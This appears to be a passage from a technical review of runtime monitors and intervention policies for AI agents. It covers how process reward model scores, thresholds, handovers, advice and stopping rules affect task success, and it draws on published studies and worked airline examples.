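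With a target of 10 per cent false alarms, the 27-billion-parameter agent gained 3.2 points when it restarted with the earlier changes in place and 0.6 points when it restarted cold. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B gained 4.0 points with the 10 per cent target and 3.8 with the 25 per cent target, while Gemma4-31B gained 3.0 with both. Only the 27-billion-parameter agent benefited from the extra alarms at the 25 per cent target.

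After an alarm, the system lets the old run finish the change it is making and waits for five steps without further edits. When Wang and colleagues cut runs off immediately, they lost 15 of the 80 good runs instead of 7, because the new run often started from half-finished code.

The gain required more tokens. For Qwen3.6-27B with the 25 per cent target, restarting with the earlier changes used 44 per cent more than no intervention, and a cold restart used 18 per cent more. Wang and colleagues also chose the thresholds using scores from the test runs, although they report nearly the same results when they used separate runs to choose them.

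This approach suits code unusually well because a new run can apply or discard the first run's changes with one command. An airline could give a new run the customer's details and the fare rules that the first run looked up. But if the first run had already cancelled a ticket, the new run couldn't simply discard that change.

### What the alarm tells the agent

The warnings in *The Intervention Paradox* said only that the critic predicted failure. In *Actionable Hallucination Detection*, Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026) tested how much a more precise message helps. Before each tool call runs, their detector checks it for invented values, such as a travel date the user never gave, and blocks the call if it finds one. One version of the message says only that the call was blocked because of a hallucination, and the other names the invented value.

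| 500 tasks with a simulated user | No intervention | General message | Specific message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 16.4% | 20.3% | 22.1% |
| Required values supplied correctly | 54.8% | 41.9% | 54.4% |
| Runs that recovered after a block | – | 23.9% | 37.0% |
| Correct calls blocked by mistake | – | 9.4% | 2.9% |

The specific message helped the agent recover by letting it ask the customer for the date. After the general message, the agent often kept guessing and sometimes changed values that had been correct. However, the difference in completed tasks is within the margin of error. The detector was the same in both cases, so the lower rate of mistaken blocks probably reflects a change in the agent's later calls.

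These tasks were favourable to intervention. The simulated user deliberately left out information, the agent failed 84 per cent of the time without help, and each error had an obvious remedy. On 200 tasks with unfamiliar tools, the specific message still raised recovery from 20.0 to 29.3 per cent, but the agent completed only about 2 per cent of the tasks whichever method was used.

A longer message isn't always more useful. Vasudev and colleagues replaced their standard warning with an explanation of the suspicious step, written by the agent's own model. Qwen's success on HotpotQA rose from 49.7 to 54.0 per cent, while MiniMax's fell from 36.7 to 24.7. The same model had chosen the step, so its explanation may have added doubt without adding information.

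### Advice from a stronger model

A stronger model can supply information the agent lacks. *When Agents Go Astray* (Gandhi et al., 2025) introduced SWE-PRM, which gives software agents written feedback during the run, based on a list of common errors. When Wang and colleagues tested it with Claude Sonnet 4 giving the feedback, the success rate rose by 4.2 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.8 for Gemma4-31B, but fell by 3.2 for Qwen3.6-27B.

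Wang and colleagues suggest that strong agents gain less from advice and lose more from interruptions. The results and the formula are both consistent with that explanation. Qwen3.5-9B failed 52 per cent of its tasks and Qwen3.6-27B failed 33 per cent, so the second agent would gain less even if r and d were the same for both.

In *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) had a stronger model advise three agents and separated the effect of the advice from that of its timing. Their monitor uses fixed rules instead of a PRM to detect ten patterns, such as repeating an action, spending too long on one phase, or submitting a fix without testing it. When it detects one, the stronger model suggests a next step. The system blocks an action that would skip an essential phase or continue a loop, and lets other actions run with the advice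 attached.

The table shows the share of problems solved in the Python part of SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks.

| Agent | No intervention | Standard advice when a rule is triggered | Adviser every five steps | Adviser when a rule is triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.8% | 25.0% | 28.8% | 34.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.2% | 18.9% | 26.1% | 28.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 52.5% | 54.2% | 54.5% | 58.0% |

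With the same rules for when to intervene, replacing standard advice with the adviser's added 9 percentage points for the first two agents and 4 for the third. Using those rules instead of a fixed schedule added 5, 2 and 3 points, respectively. The percentages are consistent with a set of 264 problems, which would mean better timing led to the agents solving 6 to 14 more problems. The evidence is therefore stronger for the content of the advice than for its timing.

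All three agents did better even with an adviser on a fixed schedule than with no intervention, so frequent interruptions aren't always harmful. MiniMax-M2.5 is a later version of the model that did so badly in *The Intervention Paradox*. The newer version may handle interruptions better, or it may just have received better advice. Either way, an operator can't assume that a model will always react to interruptions the same way.

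Advice can also do harm by prescribing too much. In another method, SAGE, the same adviser reads a finished run and writes a complete new plan for a second attempt. This lowered the success rate by 3 points for DeepSeek-V3 and 2 for MiniMax-M2.5, and raised it by 5 for Gemini. In one case, the agent followed the plan to look for a file that didn't exist, and failed a problem it had solved on the first attempt. An agent can abandon a suggestion for the next step more easily than a plan it has to follow.

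But part of the gain comes simply from involving a stronger model. An operator who can afford the adviser should also test how well it does the whole task by itself.

### When the alarm only stops the run

An alarm that only stops the run has a recovery rate of zero, so its break-even failure rate is 100 per cent. It can never increase the number of successes, so it is useful only if it saves computation or prevents damage.

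Stopping is also the easiest intervention to test, because an operator can replay completed runs and check where the alarm would have ended them. The effect of a warning depends on how the agent would have responded to it, which the operator can't see in a completed run.

In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor for software agents on replayed runs. The monitor consists of five 7-billion-parameter models that read the last three tool calls at step 5 and at every third step after that. They set the threshold with the aim of stopping at most 5 per cent of successful runs. On 425 runs by GPT-5.6 Luna on SWE-bench Verified, the monitor would have stopped 6 of the 119 failing runs and 3 of the 306 successful ones, and reduced the total cost per solved task by 4.5 per cent.

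More powerful verifiers caught more failures but cost too much. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, the alarm caught 20 per cent of the failing runs and lost 8 per cent of the successful ones. The cost per solved task more than doubled, mostly because the judge was expensive to run. When Claude Opus 5 monitored a different agent, it ranked the runs better than any other monitor in the study but raised the cost per solved task by a third.

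On the Python part of SWE-bench Pro, StopLoss lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's total spending by about 45 per cent and its cost per solved task by 24 per cent. But it also stopped 40 of the 144 runs that would have succeeded, a loss of 28 per cent, when the threshold was meant to allow only 5 per cent. That trade may suit someone with a fixed budget and an endless supply of tasks, but an airline still has to serve the customers whose runs it stopped.

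### A difference of 0.01 in the threshold

*SmartSwitch* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that intervenes when a model solving a mathematics problem drops a promising idea too soon. The system watches for words like "alternatively" and uses a PRM to score the idea that the model is leaving. If the score is above 0.7, the system goes back to that idea and adds a message encouraging the model to continue. The alarm responds to a high score because the risk here is that the model will abandon good work.

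The table shows the share of problems that five models solved from AIME 2024:

| Threshold | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 28.9% | 55.5% | 69.7% | 72.6% | 79.5% |
| 0.68 | 30.0% | 53.3% | 66.7% | 63.3% | 73.3% |
| 0.69 | 30.0% | 43.3% | 70.0% | 63.3% | 73.3% |
| 0.70 | 40.0% | 66.7% | 76.7% | 76.7% | 86.7% |
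| 0.71 | 30.0% | 43.3% | 70.0% | 63.3% | 73.3% |

For the smallest model, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.71 lowered the score from 40 to 30 per cent, a difference of three problems on the 30-problem exam. If each problem was run only once, each score would have a standard error of almost 9 percentage points, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

The results with intervention appear to come from single runs, although Zhang and colleagues state that they averaged 32 runs per problem. All 20 of these results equal a whole number of problems out of 30. An average over 32 runs would usually fall between whole numbers, as the results without intervention do. If each result did cover 32 runs of all 30 problems, or 960 runs, a difference of 96 runs would be too large to dismiss.

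The threshold is also an implausible explanation for the pattern. Raising it from 0.69 to 0.70 affects only ideas with scores between those values. Yet all five models did best at 0.70, and each had exactly the same result at 0.69 as at 0.71. At the other three thresholds, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and QwQ-32B always did worse than without intervention.

A separate test gives better evidence for choosing when to intervene. On the 2025 examination, the smallest model solved 20.0 per cent of the problems without intervention, 18.9 per cent when the system intervened at every change of idea, up to the same limit of three times, and 36.7 per cent when the PRM decided when to intervene. But with three other PRMs it solved only 21 to 25 per cent, and the test has only 30 problems. An operator would need far more tasks, and several runs of each, to tell whether a threshold of 0.70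 is better than one of 0.71.

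## Choosing when to intervene by what the intervention would achieve

Recovery and disruption rates are averages over many runs, but when an alarm goes off, the operator has to decide whether to intervene in one run at one step. The right choice depends on how likely that run is to succeed with the intervention and without it. A PRM's score is at best an estimate of the probability of success without intervention.

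### The rule for a single prefix

For a given prefix, let p_continue be the probability of success if the agent carries on, and p_intervene the probability of success after the intervention. The cost of the intervention, c, is a fraction of the value of a success. If a completed flight change is worth £20 to the airline and a handover takes £2 of staff time, c is 0.1. The airline should intervene when

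p_intervene − c > p_continue

The left side minus the right side is the intervention's *advantage*. Lin and colleagues define it more generally, as the expected value of intervening minus the expected value of continuing.

Suppose a handover to staff has the same 0.7 chance of success in every case and costs 0.1, on a scale where a success is worth 1. Handing over is then worth 0.6, so the airline should do it whenever the agent's own chance of success is below 0.6, which means its risk of failure is above 0.4. The airline needs only a calibrated PRM to apply this threshold.

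The threshold stops working if a handover's chance of success varies between runs. In one run, the agent is confused about which of two bookings to change, and staff would succeed with probability 0.7. In another, nearly every Friday flight is full, and staff would succeed with probability 0.1. The agent's risk of failure is 0.8 in both, so any threshold on that risk treats them the same. But the advantage of handing over is 0.7 − 0.1 − 0.2 = +0.4 in the first run and 0.1 − 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.2 in the second.

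A threshold on risk can still be the best rule when the handover's chance of success varies with the agent's risk of failure, f. If that chance falls from 0.9 to 0.6 as f rises from 0 to 1, the advantage of intervening is 0.7f − 0.2, and the best threshold is about 0.29. Lin and colleagues point out that a threshold on risk is optimal only if the advantage rises steadily with the risk.

The price of a failure matters too. If a failure loses w times what a success earns, the rule becomes

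(1 + w) × (p_intervene − p_continue) > c

With w = 1, a handover with a penalty of 0.1 is better than continuing if it raises the chance of success by more than 0.05. But stopping the run has a value of 0, which may now be better than both. In the run with the full flights, continuing is worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 and a handover is worth 0.1 − 0.9 − 0.1 = −0.9, so the airline should stop the run and tell the customer.

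### Intervening now or one step later

The rule compares intervening now with never intervening, but the operator can also wait. Suppose handing over now is worth 0.6 and the agent has a 0.5 chance of success if left alone. The next tool call will show whether that chance is really 0.9 or 0.1, which are equally likely.

If the next call is a search, the airline can let it run and hand over only if the run then looks bad. Waiting is worth 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75, which is better than handing over immediately. If the next call is a cancellation that would leave staff with only a 0.2 chance of rescuing a bad run, waiting is worth 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, and the airline should hand over first. Lin and colleagues call this an optimal-stopping problem, because waiting can provide useful evidence but can also remove the chance to recover.

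### Learning to defer

The one-step version of the rule predates AI agents. In 1970, the engineer C. K. Chow studied classifiers that can decline to answer for a fixed penalty c. Such a classifier should answer only if its confidence is at least 1 − c, which is an ordinary threshold.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, replaced the fixed cost with an expert who can also be wrong. If all mistakes cost the same and asking is free, the best rule is to defer when

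max_y P(Y = y | x) ≤ P(M = Y | x)

The left side is the probability that the model's best answer to case x is correct, and the right side is the probability that the expert's answer M is correct. A model that is 80 per cent sure about a chest X-ray should defer if the radiologist gets 95 per cent of similar X-rays right, but not if the radiologist gets 70 per cent right.

Mozannar and Sontag also show that it can be a mistake to train the model first and add the deferral rule afterwards. A model of limited flexibility may then try to fit cases that the expert would handle anyway, and do worse on the rest. Their method treats "defer" as one more possible answer and trains everything together. For a case with correct answer y and expert's answer m, the training penalty is

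−log P(y) − 1[m = y] × log P(defer)

The second term rewards deferring only on cases the expert got right, so the training data must include the expert's answers. A hospital may have these in the radiologist's past readings, but the record of an agent's run doesn't show how a handover at step 6 would have ended, because no handover took place there.

### Replaying a run and trying every action

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, obtained those missing results by experiment. They released the paper in June 2026 and later revised it, removing one experiment because its comparison hadn't followed the same procedure as the rest. Their method, *prefix branching*, has four steps:

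1. Let the agent finish a task and choose some prefixes from the run.
2. Replay the recorded actions up to a prefix, and discard the replay if it differs from the original at any step.
3. From that point, try each available action separately. In the main tests the actions were to continue to the end, hand over, or quit.
4. Score each result. In ALFWorld, success earns 1, failure loses 1, a handover costs 0.05 and each further step costs 0.01. Quitting is worth 0.

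Suppose the agent would fail after ten more steps from some prefix, while the expert would succeed after eight. Continuing is worth −1.10, and handing over is worth 1 − 0.05 − 0.08 = 0.87. A monitor that lets the agent continue has a *regret* of 1.97, the value of the best available choice minus the value of the choice it made. Zhang and colleagues compare monitors by their average regret on prefixes from new tasks.

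The agents were two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. In the main ALFWorld test, the expert was the game's own planner, which took over until it finished the task or reached the 20-step limit. The test covered 568 prefixes from 84 tasks, divided among 26 repetitions with different models, seeds and sizes.

Each branch ran only once, so some of the "best" actions were due to luck. Zhang and colleagues checked this by rerunning the continuation and the handover five times from 72 ALFWorld prefixes. The best action changed for only three prefixes.

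### Why recalibration doesn't help

A *summary* is anything a monitor computes from a prefix, such as a failure score. Zhang and colleagues call a summary *sufficient for control* if a rule that uses only the summary can choose a best action at every prefix. When the only actions are continuing and intervening, the summary must show whether the advantage is positive or negative, except where the two actions are equally good.

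The risk of failure is 0.8 in both flight changes above, so a rule based on risk alone must treat them the same way. If the two kinds of run are equally common and stopping isn't an option, the best such rule hands over every time and gains 0.1 on average. A rule that could distinguish the runs would hand over only in the first kind and gain 0.2 on average. Using risk alone therefore loses the airline 0.1 per run on average, even if it knows the risk exactly.

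Recalibration with a strictly increasing function T changes the scores but keeps their order. For a score g and a threshold t,

T(g) > T(t) exactly when g > t

Every threshold on the new score therefore flags the same prefixes as some threshold on the old one. Calibration lets an operator calculate a threshold from the harm that unnecessary and missed interventions would do, instead of searching for one, but it can't improve on the best threshold on the old score.

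In the ALFWorld data, handing over was the best action for 46 per cent of high-risk prefixes (those with a failure score above 0.7), and quitting was best for 48 per cent. The two groups were mixed together across that whole range of scores.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how recalibration affected regret. Platt scaling reduced the calibration error of the agent's stated confidence from 0.463 to 0.006, but regret stayed at 0.318, even though they chose new thresholds. For the separate failure score, Platt scaling lowered the calibration error from 0.060 to 0.047, and regret stayed at 0.358. Isotonic regression gives some neighbouring scores the same value, which can remove useful distinctions, and it raised the failure score's regret to 0.462.

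### Changing only the training label

The central experiment varied only what the predictor learned to predict. The predictor was a random forest, which averages many decision trees. Its 26 inputs were simple features such as the step number, the number of available commands, the type of the agent's latest action and the agent's stated confidence. Two thresholds on its output assigned each prefix to one of the three actions.

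Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison on a second set, with six prefixes spread evenly over each run.

| Predictor's training label | Regret, main set | Regret, second set |
|---|---|---|
| Whether continuing fails | 0.513 | 0.295 |
| Value of continuing | 0.451 | 0.245 |
| Whether the handover succeeds | 0.124 | 0.081 |
| Advantage of the handover | 0.152 | 0.148 |
| Value of the handover | 0.094 | 0.098 |
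| Values of both, predicted separately | 0.069 | 0.095 |

Replacing the failure label with the value of the handover cut regret from 0.513 to 0.094. Most monitors use failure labels. Chen and colleagues, for example, decide whether a run needed intervention by how it ended without one.

The advantage did worse than the value of the handover, even though the rule uses the advantage, probably because quitting is also an option. An advantage of 0.5 could mean that the handover is worth 0.8 and continuing is worth 0.3, or that they are worth −0.5 and −1.0, in which case quitting is best. In these tasks, a low handover value usually meant that the agent would fail too, so the handover value alone was a good guide to all three actions.

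Part of the failure score's poor result comes from badly chosen thresholds. In the main set, each repetition had only 4 to 20 prefixes for choosing them. The ordinary failure-score rule, with a fixed order of actions, had a regret of 0.506, compared with 0.110 for a more flexible controller that used the features directly. When Zhang and colleagues chose the failure score's thresholds and order of actions from the test results, its regret fell to 0.275. That figure is too optimistic, but better thresholds might have closed up to 0.23 of the 0.40 gap. The training label still made a large difference in the second set, which had nearly 60 prefixes for choosing thresholds.

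On the second set, the failure score was also no better than having no monitor. Its ordinary rule had a regret of 0.286, compared with 0.263 for handing over at every prefix. Handing over was the best action on 78 per cent of those prefixes.

### A real handover on 300 new tasks

A perfect planner isn't available for most real work, so Zhang and colleagues then tested a handover to GPT-5.4 on 300 new ALFWorld tasks. They trained the controllers on branches with the same handover and kept them fixed after that. After every step by the small model, the controller chose whether to continue, hand over or quit.

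| Policy | Handed over | Succeeded | Failed | Quit | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never intervene | 0% | 24% | 76% | 0% | −0.719 |
| Always hand over | 100% | 40% | 60% | 0% | −0.391 |
| Thresholds on the failure score | 48% | 37% | 36% | 27% | −0.146 |
| Controller trained on branches | 35% | 45% | 27% | 28% | 0.020 |
| Quit at the first decision | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | −0.010 |

The controller trained on branches had a higher success rate than the failure score and handed tasks over less often. Its success rate was even higher than that of handing over every task, perhaps because the small model could finish some tasks that GPT-5.4 couldn't. Its average value was higher than the failure score's in all six repetitions.

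However, its value was only 0.030 above that of quitting immediately, and the paper gives no margin of error for that difference. The value depends heavily on the penalty for failure. With no penalty, the same runs would average about 0.29. If the penalty were three times the reward for success, they would average about −0.51, and an operator would do better not to attempt the tasks, unless a controller trained with that penalty quit more often.

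The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of better handovers from the effect of better decisions to quit. The two policies quit about equally often, but they may have quit on different tasks. Zhang and colleagues suggest next testing both policies with the same number of handovers.

### Interventions too weak to be worth timing

The gain from better timing depends on how much the intervention can achieve. Zhang and colleagues also tested the controller on ScienceWorld, a text game of science tasks, and on two question sets, GSM8K and HotpotQA. In ScienceWorld, the intervention carried out the next three steps of a known solution. On the question sets, the same model answered again, using a Python calculation for GSM8K and a document search for HotpotQA.

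| Tasks | Regret with failure score | Regret with feature-based controller |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.506 | 0.110 |
| ScienceWorld | 0.245 | 0.169 |
| GSM8K | 0.423 | 0.394 |
| HotpotQA | 0.436 | 0.417 |

The difference on HotpotQA is within the margin of error, and the difference on GSM8K is small. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues replaced the second attempt with the correct answer and retrained both monitors. The gain on GSM8K rose from 0.028 to 0.127, so the weak second attempt was probably limiting the gain there. On HotpotQA, the gain rose only from 0.043 to 0.052.

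When an intervention always succeeds, the rule is again a simple threshold on the probability of failure, p. In this test, a correct answer was worth 1, a wrong answer was worth −0.5, and intervening subtracted 0.1. Continuing was therefore worth 1 − 1.5p and intervening was worth 0.9, so it was best to intervene whenever p was above 1/15, or about 7 per cent. Any remaining gain came from estimating and using p better, rather than from information that the true probability leaves out.

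Asking an agent to reconsider helped even less in a small ALFWorld pilot. The same model reflected on its action or replanned its next three steps, and each version was tested at eight prefixes. The new attempt completed the task in at most three of the eight cases, and in at most one case it did better than continuing. Every controller trained on these results chose to quit.

Intervention-based labels also did less well when the expert planner took only two or three steps before returning control to the agent. Predictors trained on a single intervention label then had higher average regret than the predictor trained on failure, and only predicting both values separately still helped. Each version had just six repetitions with 16 test prefixes, but the result matters for warnings and short advice, which also return control to the agent.

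A PRM trained on rollouts can estimate the chance of success if the agent continues, and one trained on rollouts that start with a handover could estimate the chance of success after a handover. A PRM that reads the full text might predict both better than 26 simple features can, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test a PRM.

### The faulty step and the best step to intervene

Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, a paper from October 2026, tried interventions at every step except the last. They took 1,864 runs by two open-weight models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B, on ALFWorld, WebShop and AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated phone and web apps. At each step they inserted one of four kinds of message and let the agent finish:

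- a reflection by the agent's own model on its progress
- a critique by a checker that could inspect a copy of the environment
- the next action, chosen by a stronger model
- advice from the agent's own model, based on a list of common failures

This produced about 82,000 continuations. On AppWorld, every kind of message lowered the average score of successful runs when added at a random step, by up to 0.14 for Gemma and 0.32 for Qwen on a scale from 0 to 1.

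Li and colleagues then compared the results with 14 measures of the agent's uncertainty, calculated from the probabilities it gave to its own words. Together, these measures predicted which AppWorld runs would fail with an AUROC of up to 0.73. But the measures that best identified failing runs weren't the best at finding the steps where a message helped.

Finding the agent's mistake didn't show when to intervene either. In failed runs that a message could rescue, the first error, as judged afterwards, tended to be in the last third of the run, but messages helped most in the middle. Messages sent at steps judged incorrect also helped less than messages sent at steps judged correct. Even a PRM that locates mistakes perfectly could therefore trigger an intervention too late.

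At each step, their monitor, VoS (Value of Steering), uses the 14 measures to predict how much a message would change the final score. It intervenes at most once, and only if the predicted gain is above a threshold. Li and colleagues recorded the highest predicted gain in each successful training run and set the threshold to allow between 5 and 30 per cent of those runs to exceed it. This resembles the method of setting a threshold on whole runs, but it has no guarantee because they retrained the predictor afterwards.

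When used during a run, VoS raised the success rate on AppWorld from 69.0 to 73.6 per cent for Gemma and from 65.5 to 66.6 per cent for Qwen. On ALFWorld, it raised Gemma's rate from 74.5 to 82.6 per cent and Qwen's from 52.5 to 71.1 per cent. Qwen's large gain on ALFWorld depended little on good timing, since sending every run one message already raised its rate to 69.0 per cent. The same policy lowered Qwen's success rate on AppWorld by 9.9 points.

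Some of the gain also comes from running the agent again. After Li and colleagues subtracted this effect, Qwen's gain on AppWorld during a run disappeared.

They also retrained the monitor on other labels, including the two usual kinds for PRMs. "After the run" means the monitor reviews a finished run and can go back to any step. The table shows Gemma's success rate on AppWorld, which was 69.0 per cent without intervention.

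| Monitor's training label | After the run | During the run |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the run fails | 69.3% | 72.5% |
| Whether each step is correct | 71.6% | 72.6% |
| Success rate of rollouts without intervention | 71.4% | 72.1% |
| Measured effect of the message | 73.4% | 73.6% |

The measured effect was the best label in both cases. During a run, however, it led the others by only 1.0 to 1.5 points on test sets of about 129 tasks, where one task is worth 0.8 points. This is far weaker evidence than Zhang and colleagues' ALFWorld result. The lead may be small because VoS can't quit. In ALFWorld, much of the failure score's poor performance came from prefixes where the score didn't show whether to hand over or give up.

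VoS learned when to send a message, but not which kind to send. The best steps for sending one kind were almost unrelated to the best steps for sending another. In five of six comparisons with Gemma, letting the monitor choose the kind with the highest predicted gain did worse than always sending the advice based on common failures. The method also needs the agent's word probabilities, so Li and colleagues tested it only on open-weight models.

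### Choosing a threshold from paired runs

An operator who already has a verifier can use branching to set its threshold, without training a new predictor:

1. Fix the intervention, including its exact wording and the model that carries it out, and set the costs of an intervention and a failure relative to a success.
2. Record runs without intervention in a copy of the environment that allows replay. Divide them by task into one group for choosing the threshold and another for testing it.
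3. Pick a few candidate thresholds, and find the first step in each run where each of them would raise an alarm.
4. Replay the run to that step, intervene, and let it finish. The original run already shows one result of continuing.
5. For each threshold, add up the gains and losses over all runs, including the cost of every intervention. Runs without an alarm count as zero.
6. Choose the threshold with the highest total, then measure its gain again on the second group. If no total is positive, don't intervene.

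Suppose the airline has 100 recorded runs, of which 60 succeeded. A handover costs 0.1 and a failure costs nothing beyond the lost success. The invented results are:

| Success score below which the alarm goes off | Runs with an alarm | Succeeded without handover | Succeeded with handover | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 15 | 1 | 3 | +0.5 |
| 0.4 | 35 | 8 | 22 | +10.5 |
| 0.6 | 55 | 22 | 36 | +8.5 |
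| 0.8 | 80 | 44 | 58 | +6.0 |

At 0.2 the alarm is rarely wrong, but it comes so late that staff can rescue few runs. The best threshold is 0.4, which gives 14 extra successes from 35 handovers. If 16 runs changed from failure to success and 2 from success to failure, the gain of 10.5 has a standard error of about 4. The airline could be fairly confident that the handover helps, but it would need many more runs to tell whether 0.4 is better than 0.6.

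If the airline also limits false alarms, it should rule out thresholds that would produce too many before comparing gains. It should also check whether the gain differs between kinds of prefix with similar scores, such as those before and after a payment. If it does, separate thresholds may work better than one, or the airline could train a second predictor for success after a handover.

Zhang and colleagues found that branching, which runs both the continuation and the handover, took 2.08 times as long as the continuation alone on ALFWorld and 2.04 times as long on ScienceWorld. Replay can also be slow, and each repetition of their second ALFWorld test took 4 to 17 hours to collect. The finished controller needed only 1.4 milliseconds per decision.

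Training a predictor doesn't require every branch. In a separate ALFWorld test with four actions, Zhang and colleagues kept 92 per cent of the gain from 480 extra branches by using only the quarter where the predictor was least certain. A random quarter kept 79 per cent. An operator should reduce the number of branches this way only in the training data. The most uncertain cases aren't representative of the runs the alarm will monitor, so they shouldn't be used alone to choose a threshold.

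An airline without a test copy of its booking system can't replay a run. It could instead hand over a random half of the runs that raise an alarm and compare the outcomes of the two halves. This would measure the average gain from handing over at the current threshold, but the experiment would be reasonable only where staff can still reverse the mistakes.

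## Whether scores and thresholds carry over to other tasks and agents

The airline chose its threshold of 0.4 using one agent that changes flights. If the agent later starts booking hotels, or the airline replaces the underlying model, three things need checking:

- *Ranking on new tasks*: whether the verifier still scores good runs above bad ones when the tasks are different.
- *Ranking of new policies*: whether it still does so when a different model does the work.
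- *The error rate of a fixed threshold*: whether the old threshold still causes the same share of false alarms and catches the same share of failures.

Most published tests are about ranking. But the error rate can change a great deal while the ranking stays the same.

### The same ranking with nearly three times the false alarms

Suppose the lowest scores of successful flight changes are normally distributed with a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.18, and those of failing runs have a mean of 0.45 and the same standard deviation. A threshold of 0.4 is 1.67 standard deviations below the mean for successful runs, so about 5 per cent of them set off the alarm.

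On hotel bookings, both means are 0.10 lower, perhaps because the verifier knows less about hotels:

| | Flights, threshold 0.4 | Hotels, threshold 0.4 | Hotels, threshold 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| False alarm rate | 5% | 13% | 5% |
| Power | 39% | 61% | 39% |

The change does not affect the AUROC, and someone who counted only the failures caught would think the alarm had improved. Lowering the threshold by 0.10 restores the old error rates.

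If successful and failing hotel bookings had the same distribution of scores, the AUROC would be 0.5 and no threshold would help. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) calls this *ranking collapse*, and uses *threshold shift* for failures that a new threshold can fix.

### Mathematics PRMs in other subjects

In *VersaPRM*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested mathematics PRMs on 14 subjects from MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level multiple-choice questions. They drew 150 questions per subject and removed 41 duplicates. For the table below, Llama-3.1-8B wrote 16 solutions to each question, and each solution's vote counted in proportion to its lowest step score. The table shows how many percentage points this weighting added to the accuracy of an ordinary majority vote.

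| Subject | Majority vote | Gain with *Math-Shepherd* PRM | Gain with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.4% | +1.7 | +4.8 |
| Physics | 58.5% | +3.3 | +2.9 |
| Chemistry | 58.7% | +1.5 | +2.0 |
| Law | 35.9% | +1.3 | +0.4 |
| Biology | 75.4% | 0.0 | +0.3 |
| History | 49.2% | +0.7 | +0.2 |
| Philosophy | 44.8% | −0.1 | +0.3 |

One question is worth about 0.7 points, so the gains in the last four subjects amount to at most two questions. Weighted voting is also a lenient test, because a PRM that gave every solution the same score would reproduce the majority vote. When the mathematics PRMs had to pick a single solution without voting, they failed to beat the majority vote even in related subjects such as physics and computer science.

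Zeng and colleagues then trained their own PRM, VersaPRM, on about 84,000 solutions from all 14 subjects. It did better than the mathematics PRMs in every subject. This shows that including a subject in the training data helps, but not that the PRM would work in a subject it had never seen. A further test showed that VersaPRM's advantage did not come only from learning the question format. In that test, a PRM trained on a mixture of subjects did better than one trained on the same amount of mathematics from the same source, and was slightly better at mathematics too.

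The labels came from a larger language model, and a manual check suggested that about 75 per cent of the solutions had correct labels. That accuracy depended on giving the labelling model the correct answers and clear definitions of good and bad steps. Without them, its agreement with the manual check on solutions it had originally labelled correct fell from 83 to 7 per cent. Operators who want to use model-generated labels to extend a PRM to new tasks therefore probably need tasks with known answers.

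### From mathematics to code, and from logic to mathematics

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, got a much more encouraging result. They trained one PRM on mathematics and another on code, both starting from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, and used them to choose among eight programs (four for QwQ-32B). Averaged over four coding benchmarks, the share of problems solved was:

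| Model writing the code | Majority vote | Mathematics PRM | Code PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 55.4% | 60.0% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 62.8% | 65.2% | 64.3% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 64.4% | 65.5% | 65.2% |

The mathematics PRM did better than the code PRM in eight of the twelve comparisons, equally well in two and worse in two. That is good evidence that it learned something useful for code. But it may also have done better because the code PRM was poor. A language model labelled the code data, whereas the mathematics data included the human labels of PRM800K.

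Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, studied transfer from formal logic to mathematics. They generated correct chains of logical deductions, inserted an error at a chosen step, recalculated all the later steps from the wrong result, and translated the chains into ordinary prose. The position of the first error is thus known without human labels. Training on this data raised accuracy in choosing among eight solutions to a logic problem from 52.8 to 59.1 per cent with Llama-3.1-8B and from 56.7 to 61.5 per cent with Qwen-2.5-7B.

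Llama's F1 on ProcessBench's mathematical solutions rose from 4.1 to 10.0 with 5,000 training examples and to 19.2 with 20,000. The best PRM in the original ProcessBench comparison averaged 56.5. Some of Llama's improvement may come simply from learning how to give a verdict on each step. Chi and Wang call the transfer preliminary.

The three studies tested different things, which may explain why they seem to disagree about how well PRMs transfer. In both code and mathematics, a reader can often check a step against the steps before it. A step in a legal argument may depend on a rule that appears nowhere in the text, so the verifier must have learned the rule already. The 72-billion-parameter model in one study has probably learned more of what it needs than the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in the other two. Zeng and colleagues also found that a PRM that started from a Qwen model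 specialized in mathematics gained less from their mixed data than one that started from Llama, which they attribute to Qwen's weaker general knowledge.

The measures differ too. Choosing the best of eight programs requires only a rough comparison, while ProcessBench requires a verdict on every solution and the exact step where any error occurs. The low ProcessBench scores are therefore more relevant to an alarm than the good results on code.

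### New tools and codebases

For agents, the results also depend on how far the new tasks are from the training data. On ToolPRMBench, the PRMs for mathematics and web navigation scored close to chance. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models aren't enough without specialized training, and that reinforcement learning plays a key role in generalization. Their PRM, trained with reinforcement learning, did far better than chance on the two benchmarks that hadn't supplied its training data, though not as well as the best general-purpose models.

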